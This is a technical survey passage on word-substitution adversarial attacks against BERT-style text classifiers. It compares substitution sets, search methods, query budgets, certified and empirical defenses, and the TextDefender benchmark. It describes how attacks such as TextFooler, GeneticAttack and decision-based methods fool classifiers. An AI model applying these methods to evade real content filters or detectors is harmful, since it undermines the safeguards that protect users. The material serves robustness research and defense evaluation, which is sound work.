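People also introduce grammatical errors when they write adversarial examples, so a new error doesn't show that a machine wrote the text. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), the number of grammatical errors rose in 34.7% of the texts when people chose the substitutions, and in 22.4% when SememePSO, the best automatic attack in the comparison, chose them.

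For some purposes, a grammar check excludes texts that an evaluation should include. Roth and colleagues mention an attack that imitates non-native English speakers. A classifier that fails on "IBM to hires even more new workers" may also fail on what these speakers really write, and an evaluation that discards such texts would miss the problem.

Fine part-of-speech tags could catch many of the verb errors that LanguageTool misses, especially if the filter also stopped nouns and verbs from replacing each other. But they would also rule out some good changes. A filter that separates singular from plural nouns would reject TFAdjusted's change from "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", so the evaluation would miss a real mistake by the classifier.

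## Substitution sets and who is allowed to know them

Similarity, part-of-speech and grammar checks can only reject candidate replacements for a word. If an attack's list of candidates, called the substitution set, contains no good synonym, the checks either reject every candidate or, if they are loose, accept an invalid one. The substitution set also matters to the defender, because several defenses train on the words the attacker is expected to use.

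### Four sources of replacement words

Most attacks take their replacement words from WordNet, counter-fitted embeddings, or a language model such as BERT. PWWS uses WordNet, while TextFooler takes 50 neighbors per word from the embeddings and GeneticAttack takes eight. A language model can predict replacements with the original word hidden (masked-word prediction) or visible (reconstruction). Its suggestions depend on the context, whereas WordNet and the embeddings give the same candidates for a word in every text.

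WordNet groups synonyms by sense. For "recommend", it lists "commend" under the sense "express a good opinion of", and "urge" and "advocate" under "push for something". Only the first sense fits "I highly recommend it", but PWWS pools the lists, so all three words are candidates, and its selection method doesn't favor "commend". In news items, PWWS changed "around the world" to "around the cosmos", and "a scientist who analyzed his blood" to "a scientist who analyzed his lineage".

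Chiang and Lee checked the word replacements in 4,140 AG News texts that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. The attack had replaced 26,600 words, about six per text. Of the replacements, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word. A program decided which sense each word had, so some labels are probably wrong. An appendix table for the same number of replacements gives a right-sense share of 16.2%. Both figures are fairly close to the 13% of PWWS substitutions that people accepted in context in the survey by Hauser and colleagues.

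The other three sources contain even fewer synonyms. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News, collected 30 candidates for each word from every source, and used WordNet to sort them by type. The table gives the average number of each type among the 30.

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted neighbors | Masked-word prediction | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-sense synonyms | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
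| Wrong-sense synonyms | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other forms of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Other words | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

An average of 0.22 means that at most 22% of the words had even one right-sense synonym among their 30 nearest neighbors. (Chiang and Lee name BERT-Attack as an example of masking and BAE as an example of reconstruction, the reverse of how the two attacks' own papers describe them. Their counts are for the methods, so this doesn't affect the table.)

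These counts use WordNet as the standard, and nobody rated the "other words". Many are clearly bad, such as "Appliance", "Computers" and "Chore", which are among the counter-fitted neighbors for "Team" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date". But reconstruction produced "announces" for "Sets", which fits the headline well although WordNet doesn't list it as a synonym of "set". Synonyms in any sense and other forms of the same word together make up only about 9% of TextFooler's actual replacements on AG News, yet people in the survey by Hauser and colleagues accepted 24% of its substitutions in context. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that people accept quite a few words that fail the WordNet standard. The standard can also be too loose, as Chiang and Lee concede, because a synonym in the right sense may not go with the words around it, and even "I highly commend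 it" sounds a little odd.

### The size of the set and the share of words changed

An attack has more texts to choose from when it has more candidates per word or can change more words. Li and colleagues measured both effects by running five attacks on BERT while varying $K$, the number of candidates per word, and then the largest share of words that the attack could change. Accuracy under attack fell as either limit rose, but by less and less. They chose a $K$ of 50 for both datasets, and let attacks change 30% of the words in AG News and 10% in IMDB. IMDB reviews are much longer, so the lower percentage allows more changes, about 21 words in an average review compared with 13 in an average news item.

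The curves probably flatten for several reasons. An extra candidate helps an attack only if it does more damage than all the earlier ones. If damage were unrelated to a candidate's place in the list, the tenth candidate would be the most damaging so far 10% of the time, and the fiftieth only 2% of the time. In lists sorted by similarity, later candidates are also more likely to fail the similarity checks. Most successful attacks stop before they reach a generous limit on the share of words changed. TextFooler changes about 23% of the words in AG News texts on average, so raising a limit of 30% affects only the minority of attacks that need more.

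The flat part of the curve shows how many candidates an attack needs to reach nearly full strength, but not how many valid replacements a word has. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a larger $K$ gives worse adversarial examples, since nothing guarantees that all 50 words are synonyms, and Chiang and Lee's counts suggest that very few of them are.

Removing candidate words that don't fit the context can greatly raise a model's measured accuracy under attack. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, ran GeneticAttack with and without a language model that filters out such words. The filter removed 65% of the candidates on average. An undefended recurrent network kept 52.8% accuracy on AG News when the attack used the filter and 9.8% when it didn't.

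### Interval bounds on a known set

Even eight candidates per word produce far too many combinations to test. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, calculated that a typical IMDB review has about 10³¹ allowed versions. But a defender who knows the substitution set can prove that none of them changes the label.

This works only if the set stays fixed. In the original GeneticAttack, changing one word could allow or forbid changes to others, and the attack could replace the same word repeatedly and drift away from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues therefore defined the allowed words based on the original text and let the attack replace each word only once.

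Their method, interval bound propagation, starts by drawing a box around the vectors of all the words allowed in one position. If $S$ is the set of allowed words and $\phi(w)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the vector for the word $w$, the sides of the box are

$$\ell_j = \min_{w \in S} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{w \in S} \phi(w)_j.$$

Suppose a word and its two substitutes have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2). Both coordinates then range from 1 to 3. If the next layer computes $2x_1 - x_2$, its value over these ranges is at most 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and at least 2 × 1 − 3 = −1. The method passes this interval to the following layer, and so on, until it has an interval for the model's output. If every output in that interval gives the right label, the model classifies the text correctly for every combination of allowed words.

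The bound is safe but can be loose. The three words give values of 1, 1 and 4. If a positive value meant the right label, the model would be robust here, but the interval from −1 to 5 couldn't prove it. The −1 comes from the corner of the box at (1, 3), where there is no word.

Jia and colleagues reduce this problem by training the model to have tight bounds. They minimize

$$\sum_{z} \left[(1-\kappa)\, f(z,\theta) + \kappa\, u^{\text{final}}(z,\theta)\right],$$

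where $f$ is the ordinary loss on the example $z$, $u^{\text{final}}$ is the upper bound on the loss over all allowed substitutions, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the bound. Training begins with very small boxes and gradually expands them to full size. The model also learns to transform its word vectors so that a box fits them more closely. Without this step, no convolutional network achieved more than 52.2% certified accuracy, the share of texts for which the bounds prove that every allowed version gets the right label.

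The table shows their results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Training | Accuracy under GeneticAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The two columns give upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy, so the true figure for the model trained with interval bounds lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. Computing the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while GeneticAttack took more than three hours.

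The method lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. It also scales badly, because the intervals widen from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they become too loose to be useful with BERT.

Giving every word the same vector as its neighbors would be a simpler way to get a guarantee, since a substitution would then change nothing, but it would also give words with opposite meanings the same vector. Each neighbor would have to share a vector with its own neighbors too, and Jia and colleagues found that in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, these chains would merge 19,122 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

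### Training on mixtures of synonyms

Two other defenses replace the box with a smaller region, the convex hull of the word and its substitutes. This is the set of all weighted averages of their vectors:

$$\hat v = \sum_{j} w_j\, v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

For the three words in the example, the hull is a triangle that excludes the problematic corner at (1, 3). The defenses search this region for points that raise the loss and train the model on them. Like embedding-space adversarial training, this gives no guarantee, because the search may miss the worst point. But the region follows the substitutes instead of extending equally in every direction.

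Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) call their version ASCC in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*. It adjusts the weights by following the gradient, with a penalty for spreading weight over several words, because an even mixture of five synonyms is not a real word. A convolutional network trained with ASCC and the standard penalty kept 75.7% accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack, compared with 61.6% without the penalty.

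Dong and colleagues also compared the three shapes of region on IMDB, using convolutional networks and GeneticAttack. Accuracy under attack was 36.7% with training on shifts within a ball of fixed radius, as Miyato and colleagues did, 75.0% with interval bounds, and 78.2% with ASCC. On BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under GeneticAttack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%.

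Zhou, Zheng and colleagues' defense, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), starts from random mixtures and moves them in the direction that raises the loss. It also mixes the words it receives at test time and averages the model's predictions over several random mixtures. If an attacker replaces "perfect" with "spotless", the model receives mixtures of "spotless" and its synonyms, some of which may not be synonyms of "perfect". DNE therefore also trains on synonyms of synonyms, with smaller weights. When Zhou, Zheng and colleagues left these out, accuracy under GeneticAttack on IMDB fell from 75.4% to 30.4%.

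With the full method, a recurrent network lost less than two points of clean accuracy on IMDB and kept 77.2% accuracy under GeneticAttack, compared with 0.0% for an undefended network. In these experiments, DNE and ASCC both trained on the same substitution set that GeneticAttack used.

### When attacker and defender use different sets

Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing this advantage. They gave the attackers synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings and compared defenses that used the same synonyms with defenses that used neighbors in ordinary embeddings. Besides ASCC and DNE, they tested SAFER, a certified defense that averages a model's predictions over random word replacements. The table shows accuracy under attack for BERT on AG News; TextBugger is another of the benchmark's attacks.

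| Defense | TextFooler, same set | TextFooler, different sets | TextBugger, same set | TextBugger, different sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |

Undefended BERT kept 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler. All three defenses therefore lost more than half of their advantage over it: SAFER's fell from 27.5 percentage points to 12.7, DNE's from 25.8 to 9.6, and ASCC's from 19.9 to 9.1.

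The two sets overlapped considerably. About 70% of the words in the defenders' set also had an entry in the attackers' set, and for those words the attackers' set contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. By this count, roughly half of what the defenders trained on was also available to the attackers. Li and colleagues don't give the share of the attackers' words that the defenders covered, which would be a better measure of how well prepared the defenses were.

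The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of not knowing the attacker's set, because the defenders' replacement set was worse as well as different. Ordinary embeddings don't keep antonyms apart, so a defense that trains on them may learn to ignore distinctions it needs. A defender who knew nothing about the attacker could still use counter-fitted embeddings or WordNet. A test with two good but independent sets would separate the effect of not knowing the attacker's set from the effect of using a worse one.

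### Whether a shared set is a fair assumption

Li and colleagues argue that giving the defender the attacker's synonyms is unrealistic, since nobody can limit the words an attacker uses. They recommend that future work report results without this access. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, make the same objection to earlier certified defenses. They point out that real attacks may draw on up to 50 synonyms per word, generate candidates with BERT or introduce typos. Their defense needs no synonym list and certifies more than half of AG News texts against any change to up to five words.

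One argument for giving the attacker and defender the same substitution set is that defense is hard even then. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, note that a proof of robustness has to cover an exponentially large number of texts even when the defender knows the whole synonym table. Jia and colleagues point out that image models also remain hard to defend, even though researchers know in advance which changes are allowed. A common set also makes defenses easier to compare, which is why Dong and colleagues adopted an existing one and left building a better one for later.

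There is also a more basic argument for a shared set: robust accuracy is defined only relative to a set of allowed changes, so a defender who knows the set knows the rules of the test. This argument would be sufficient if the set contained every valid replacement for each word and nothing else, but existing sets are far from that. A model trained on eight neighbors per word may learn to handle those neighbors without getting better at handling synonyms in general.

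Results with a shared set are therefore reasonable evidence about a training method, but weak evidence about security. Ye and colleagues used SAFER to certify 87.35% accuracy for BERT on IMDB, even if an attacker changes every word, and inferred that accuracy under attack must be at least as high. This holds only for attacks that take their substitutes from SAFER's table, which contains words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. TextFooler accepts less similar words. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, where attacker and defender used different sets, SAFER kept 39.5% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, although the attack could change only 10% of the words. Differences in implementation may explain part of the gap.

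Defenders can train on a wider substitution set, but this can lower accuracy. When Ye and colleagues let SAFER draw its random replacements from up to 1,000 related words instead of 100, a convolutional network's clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 88.09% to 67.54%, and its certified accuracy also fell.

The benchmark may still overestimate how robust the defenses are. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the details of the detector, while defenders often don't know which attack to expect. An attacker who knew a defense's synonym table could choose good synonyms that the table leaves out. The benchmark's attackers had a different list from the defenders, but they didn't choose it based on the defenders' list.

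## Search methods and query budgets

Once the substitution set and other constraints are fixed, an attack must search the allowed texts for one that fools the model. It can test only a small share of them, and search methods differ widely in how many queries they make and how often they succeed.

### Greedy search and genetic search

TextFooler and most other word-substitution attacks rank the words by importance, then settle them one at a time in that order. For a text of $L$ words with $K$ substitutes each, ranking takes about $L$ queries, and trying the substitutes takes at most $K \times L$. With 50 substitutes per word, that is up to 2,200 queries for a 44-word news item and 10,400 for a 208-word film review, plus the ranking queries. In practice, attacks need far fewer because they stop at the first success, skip stop words, and don't query the model about candidates that fail the constraints.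 In Jin and colleagues' tests, TextFooler made about eight queries per word on 20-word reviews and five per word on news articles averaging 885 words.

This method's weakness is that it never reverses a change. A substitute that does the most damage on its own may work badly with later changes, but the attack keeps it anyway. A more thorough greedy search skips the ranking and tries every substitute for every remaining word before each change. For a 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word, it tries 1,000 texts for the first change, 950 for the second, and 10,500 in all if it has to change every word. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best texts at each step instead of one, which multiplies the number of queries.

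Genetic search keeps a population of altered texts. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to text attacks with GeneticAttack. It makes 60 copies of the original and changes one randomly chosen word in each, picking the substitute that most helps the attack. If no copy fools the model, the program draws pairs of "parents", favoring those closest to success, and builds each "child" by taking every word from one parent or the other at random. For example, "Flawless performance by the actor" and "Perfect performance by the thespian" could produce "Flawless performance by the thespian". The program then changes one more word in each child and repeats the process for up to 20 generations, keeping the best text found so far.

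In the original version, a language model narrows the substitutes to four per change, so a full run tests about 5,000 texts. The attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews, compared with 52% for a simpler attack that repeated the same procedure for changing one word on a single text. But the simpler attack also picked the words to change at random, so it was a weak form of greedy search.

### Comparing searches under the same constraints

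Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler had higher success rates than GeneticAttack, at 99.7% versus 97.0% on IMDB and 95.8% versus 70.0% on SNLI. The gap may reflect the attacks' different constraints as well as TextFooler's greedy search. TextFooler accepts less similar words, and GeneticAttack could change at most 20% of the words in a review or 25% in an SNLI sentence.

Morris and colleagues separated the effect of the search method from that of the constraints by running both search methods under TextFooler's constraints and then under TFAdjusted's much stricter ones. They attacked BERT on 1,000 short film reviews.

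| Constraints | Search | Success | Average queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (TFAdjusted) | Greedy | 10.6% | 27.1 | 11.1% |
| Strict (TFAdjusted) | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,431.6 | 11.0% |
| Loose (TextFooler) | Greedy | 91.1% | 77.0 | 18.9% |
| Loose (TextFooler) | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,225.7 | 17.2% |

Genetic search has a higher success rate in both cases, by 1.4 and 3.9 percentage points, but it makes about 160 and 40 times as many queries. Changing the constraints shifts the success rate by more than 80 points, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser constraints.

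The main results in the same paper give TextFooler's success rate on these reviews as 86.6%, the figure implied by Jin and colleagues' original accuracies. A new run in TextAttack gave 91.1%. The version of the code therefore changed the success rate by 4.5 points, which is more than the gain from genetic search.

A paper that introduces a new search method and new constraints together can't show which of them raised the success rate. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, found this problem in several papers. One of those papers compared its own attack, which had no constraint on meaning, with GeneticAttack, which had one. They recommend testing a new search method under the same constraints as the method it is meant to beat.

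### When the choice of search matters

Yoo and colleagues ran a larger comparison using substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, WordNet, and HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning. They set all similarity thresholds to 0.9 but applied the word-similarity check only to substitutes from the embeddings. The table shows some of their results for BERT on short film reviews. Particle swarm optimization, another population method, also copies words into each text from the best texts found so far.

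| Search | Success, embeddings | Queries | Success, HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 17.6% | 12 | 48.8% | 49 |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 17.0% | 29 | 53.6% | 59 |
| Greedy without ranking | 20.6% | 35 | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam search, 8 texts | 21.8% | 175 | 81.2% | 632 |
| Genetic | 21.8% | 516 | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% | 2,413 | 82.4% | 2,039 |

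With HowNet, replacing TextFooler's search with beam search raises the success rate by almost 28 points, so the small differences that Morris and colleagues found don't hold everywhere. Search probably matters most when constraints are moderately strict, because very strict constraints leave few adversarial examples to find, while very loose ones leave so many that even a crude search finds one. On the longer Yelp reviews, where TextFooler's search already succeeds 91.9% of the time with HowNet, beam search adds less than four points. Defenses often lower success rates to the middle range, so a weak search may be more misleading in tests of defended models than in tests of ordinary BERT.

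For short reviews, TextFooler's importance ranking seems mainly to help an attack succeed with fewer changes. Jin and colleagues found that a random word order badly weakened the attack, but they held the share of changed words fixed. Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue. With the embeddings, random order then did about as well as ranking, and with HowNet it did only five points worse.

Yoo and colleagues also measured attack success at fixed budgets of up to 3,000 queries for short texts and 20,000 for Yelp. On both review datasets, the ranking methods did well with small budgets, but greedy search without ranking and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. The population methods were less successful. SNLI was an exception because its sentences are so short that ranking the words uses more queries than it saves.

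Genetic search made more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons but had a higher success rate in only one. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and importance ranking for longer ones if the number of queries matters. On Yelp with the embeddings, ranking by deletion averaged 189 queries per success and had a 33.7% success rate, while beam search averaged 5,546 and had a 42.7% success rate.

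### Attacks that receive less information

All of these searches are score-based, but many commercial services return only a label. A decision-based attack uses only the label, but most single-word changes don't alter it, so they don't show whether the attack is getting closer to succeeding.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, solved this by searching backward. Their attack replaces words with random synonyms until the label flips, up to 30% of the text. It then restores as many of the original words as it can without losing the wrong label, and uses a genetic search to make the text more similar to the original. In place of a minimum similarity, it has the objective

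$$\max_{X^*}\ \mathcal{S}(X, X^*) \quad \text{such that} \quad F(X^*) \ne F(X),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the similarity between the original text $X$ and the altered text $X^*$, and $F$ gives the model's label. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews to 7.4%, compared with 11.5% for TextFooler, and changed fewer words. This doesn't mean that attacks do better with less information, because TextFooler must also meet a similarity threshold at every step.

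Later decision-based attacks start in the same way and try to improve the text with fewer queries. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets budgets as low as 50 queries for a short review. Its attack keeps changing words chosen at random from those already altered, and it can change the same word more than once. Before each query, it estimates whether the new text is worth testing, based on similarity, fluency and how often changes at that position have produced a wrong label. The table shows results against BERT at the smallest and largest budgets.

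| Dataset | Query budget | Success, TextFooler | Success, decision-based attacks | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| MR | 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% | 12.1% | 14.4% |
| AG News | 100 | 16.1% | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| AG News | 300 | 55.9% | 87.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% |
| IMDB | 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 75.0% | 93.3% | 3.7% | 8.8% |

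LBA and the four other decision-based attacks have the same success rate because they share the random starting step, and the later steps only improve a text that already fools the model. LBA's advantage is that it changes fewer words, especially on a small query budget. TextFooler does badly at 50 queries partly because ranking the words of a 20-word review uses about 20 of those queries.

Many successful attacks on short reviews are doubtful. At a budget of 100 queries, LBA succeeded on 93.6% of MR reviews, but ten volunteers gave the altered reviews their original label only 70.4% of the time. Counting only that share of the successes would lower the success rate to about 66%. On the longer IMDB reviews, the volunteers chose the original label 90.6% of the time.

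A query-free attack creates its adversarial text without querying the target. For *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) trained a small classifier on top of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to do the same task as the target but with a different dataset. Their attack keeps the first half of a text and uses GPT-2 to write the rest, steering it toward words that mislead the small classifier. The attacker then submits the result once, hoping it also misleads the target.

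Across eight datasets, Q-FAKER's success rate ranged from 0.7% on spam from the Enron email collection to 54.6% on EDENCE, a dataset for detecting sensitive information. Na and colleagues gave rival attacks ten queries per text, and TextFooler succeeded on almost none. But ten queries are too few for TextFooler to finish ranking the words in most texts, so the comparison shows little else. Q-FAKER also changes the text much more than word substitution does. Four people gave its texts about 3.8 out of 5 for preserving meaning on two datasets, although they labeled these texts almost as accurately as the originals. The attacker must also know what task the target performs.

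### Query count as a measure of robustness

Li and colleagues include query count among their measures of robustness because a model that takes more queries to fool is harder to attack. Queries cost money, and a long series of near-identical texts may alert the operator. Guo and colleagues report that TextFooler succeeds on 13.7% of short reviews with 50 queries and 51.9% with 100. A defense that doubled the number of queries needed for every success would reduce the success rate at 100 queries from 51.9% to 13.7%.

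A high query count may show only that the attack is following a noisy signal. If a defense adds randomness to the model's output, the attack may misjudge which words matter and spend up to 50 queries on each unimportant one, even though the same adversarial examples still exist. Some defenses aim for this effect. Hoang and colleagues (2023) write in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* that their main goal is to "perplex" the process of generating adversarial examples, and *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) recommends randomization partly because it disturbs the scores that guide attacks. Voting defenses can hide those scores almost entirely.

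Results from Li and colleagues show that query count and accuracy under attack can rank defenses differently. On IMDB, TextFooler made an average of 1,493 queries against RanMASK, a defense that averages predictions over randomly masked copies of the text, and 605 against a model trained with FreeLB. RanMASK kept 22.0% accuracy, while FreeLB kept 29.4%. RanMASK looks more than twice as robust by query count, but an attacker who can make enough queries will fool it more often.

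Query counts from different papers may not be comparable. Yoo and colleagues average over successful attacks only. An average that includes failures tends to be higher for models that are more accurate under attack, because failed attacks run through the whole text, so it partly repeats what accuracy under attack already measures. A count also applies only to the attack used to measure it. For example, a noisy defense disturbs a signal that query-free attacks don't use. Reporting accuracy at several query budgets, for several kinds of attack, would better show how much extra queries help an attacker.

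### Whether unlimited queries are unfair

Li and colleagues argue that attacks with massive numbers of queries are unfair to defenders because "almost no model can guarantee high prediction accuracy" against them. Their benchmark therefore caps queries at 50 times the length of the text. Greedy attacks remain nearly as effective under this cap, and testing many defenses becomes manageable. The cap also rules out population methods in practice, since Li and colleagues found in preliminary tests that genetic and particle swarm attacks were slow and did poorly under it.

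A query cap makes sense for estimating what an attacker with a given budget can do. It is harder to defend when measuring worst-case robustness, because the model misclassifies an adversarial example whether it takes 20 queries to find or 20,000. Certified defenses can guarantee accuracy against a limited set of changes, however many queries an attacker makes. Jia and colleagues achieved 74.2% certified accuracy on IMDB.

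The complaint about fairness is stronger when the constraints are loose, because a longer search is then more likely to find a text whose correct label has changed. The remedy is a better substitution set rather than a cap on queries, which discards valid adversarial examples along with invalid ones.

The cap is also high for a realistic budget. It allows 10,400 queries on an average IMDB review, while Guo and colleagues treat 1,000 as moderate.

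## Benchmarks that test defenses under common settings

Published results for the same attack on the same kind of model can differ widely. On AG News, Hauser and colleagues report that BAE succeeded on 14.3% of the texts it attacked, while Zhou and colleagues report 96.8%. A model with 94.6% clean accuracy would have 81% accuracy under attack at the first rate and 3% at the second. Both teams used TextAttack to attack the standard-sized BERT with 1,000 test texts. Their success rates for two other attacks help narrow down the cause.

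| Attack | AG News, Hauser and colleagues | AG News, Zhou and colleagues | Yelp, Hauser and colleagues | Yelp, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 65.0% | 66.0% | 92.2% | 89.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 96.8% | 31.5% | 99.5% |

PWWS, which has no similarity threshold, worked about equally well in both papers, so the two BERT models were probably about equally easy to fool. TextFooler and BAE both check sentence similarity, and both did better in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, which suggests that those tests used a looser check. Hauser and colleagues report a minimum similarity of 0.936 for BAE, while Zhou and colleagues name the sentence encoder but give no threshold. BERT-Attack, which also takes its substitutes from BERT but accepts similarities as low as 0.2, succeeded on 79.4% of AG News texts in the tests by Hauser and colleagues,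 so a looser check could account for most of the difference in BAE's results.

This explanation may not account for the whole gap. Zhou and colleagues describe BAE as inserting words as well as replacing them, which would give the attack more options, while Hauser and colleagues describe only replacements. Neither paper discusses the gap, so the explanation is an inference from their numbers.

BAE is also unusually sensitive to its constraints. When Hauser and colleagues added a minimum word similarity of 0.5, its success rate on AG News fell to 0.3%. A defense could therefore look excellent or useless depending on which version of BAE its developers ran. Comparing defenses from different papers requires retesting them under the same settings.

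### TextDefender's rules

Li and colleagues did this for eleven defenses in their benchmark, TextDefender. Every attack has to respect four limits.

| Limit | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum sentence similarity | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Maximum number of substitutes per word | 50 | 50 |
| Maximum share of words changed | 30% | 10% |
| Maximum number of queries | 50 × text length | 50 × text length |

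Zhou and colleagues provide some support for the limit on changed words. Among TextFooler's successful attacks on short film reviews that their language model judged valid, about 95% changed no more than 31% of the words. The same share needed no more than 152 queries, whereas TextDefender would allow 1,050 for a 21-word review. Limits like these would exclude few valid adversarial examples, at least on short texts, but they don't exclude invalid ones that change only a word or two.

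Li and colleagues tried five greedy attacks on undefended BERT and kept three of the strongest: TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger. Like TextFooler, TextBugger takes its substitutes from word embeddings.

Defenses must also follow rules. All start from the same BERT model, and none may use the attackers' synonym list. Defenses that combine predictions for many altered copies of a text must average the model's scores rather than take a vote among its predictions, because voting hides the scores that these attacks rely on. These defenses use 100 copies of each AG News text and 16 of each IMDB review.

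One defense, data augmentation, runs an attack on the training texts and adds the results to the training data. It fits the rules poorly because it requires knowing an attack in advance. Li and colleagues point this out but include it anyway.

### How the ranking depends on the attack

The table shows accuracy under attack for BERT and seven of the defenses. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB and removes the limit on how far training may shift the word vectors.

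| Defense | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Data augmentation | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 28.2% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
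| ASCC | 28.2% | 37.0% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 14.1% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

On AG News, FreeLB++ leads by about 13 points under TextFooler and 11 under TextBugger. Under BERT-Attack, it ranks seventh of twelve models (counting undefended BERT), behind both RanMASK and plain FreeLB. On this dataset, BERT-Attack is stronger than TextFooler against FreeLB++, by almost 10 points, but weaker against every other model in the benchmark. Testing only with TextFooler would therefore have overstated FreeLB++'s lead.

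On IMDB, FreeLB++ comes first under all three attacks, and Li and colleagues write that it wins "by a large margin". Its lead over SAFER is 5.8 points under TextFooler, 2.9 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BERT-Attack. Each accuracy figure comes from 1,000 texts, so a figure near 40% has a margin of error of about 3 points. The margin for the difference between two such figures is about 4 points if the samples are independent, and probably smaller if both defenses faced the same texts. Only the lead under TextFooler is clearly larger than that. On AG News, FreeLB's 2.1-point lead over FreeLB++ under BERT-Attack could also be chance, but RanMASK's 7.7-point lead probably isn't.

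An attacker can choose the attack that works best, so a fairer summary of each defense is its lowest score. On AG News, this is 41.8% for FreeLB++, 38.6% for data augmentation and 37.9% for RanMASK. On IMDB, it is 39.9% for FreeLB++ and 38.5% for SAFER. FreeLB++ still comes first on both datasets, but by only 3.2 points on AG News and 1.4 on IMDB. Counting a text as lost if any of the three attacks succeeds would give even lower scores, but Li and colleagues don't report those scores.

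FreeLB++ has a clearer advantage on unaltered text. Its clean accuracy is 95.1% on AG News and 93.2% on IMDB, slightly above undefended BERT on both. RanMASK loses almost three points of clean accuracy on AG News, and ASCC loses more than four on IMDB.

### Weaknesses in TextDefender's design

The similarity threshold of 0.84 comes from TextFooler, whose output fell well short of "agree" when people rated whether it preserved meaning. (Li and colleagues describe the threshold as a cosine similarity, but in TextAttack it is an angular one.)

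TextDefender's similarity check may be looser in practice than its definition implies. The definition compares the altered text with the original. When Hauser and colleagues did this on AG News, TextFooler's success rate was 25%, but it was 85% when they compared each altered version with the one before it. In TextDefender the rate is 79.6%, much closer to the second result. Perhaps TextDefender's code also compares each version with the previous one, or perhaps it encodes whole texts instead of 15-word windows, which would also weaken the check.

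Loose constraints make every model look worse than it is, but they could also change the ranking. If an attack turns "terrific" into "terrible" in a film review, a model that still calls the review positive is wrong, but the benchmark counts it as robust. A defense can therefore score higher by making a model less sensitive to words that determine the correct label. Li and colleagues didn't have people check the altered texts, so their results can't separate this effect from real robustness.

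The comparison also slightly favors FreeLB++. Li and colleagues took the settings for existing defenses from the original papers. For FreeLB++, they tried different numbers of training steps, found that accuracy under these attacks peaked at 30, and used 30 on AG News. The other defenses might also have improved if tuned for the same attacks.

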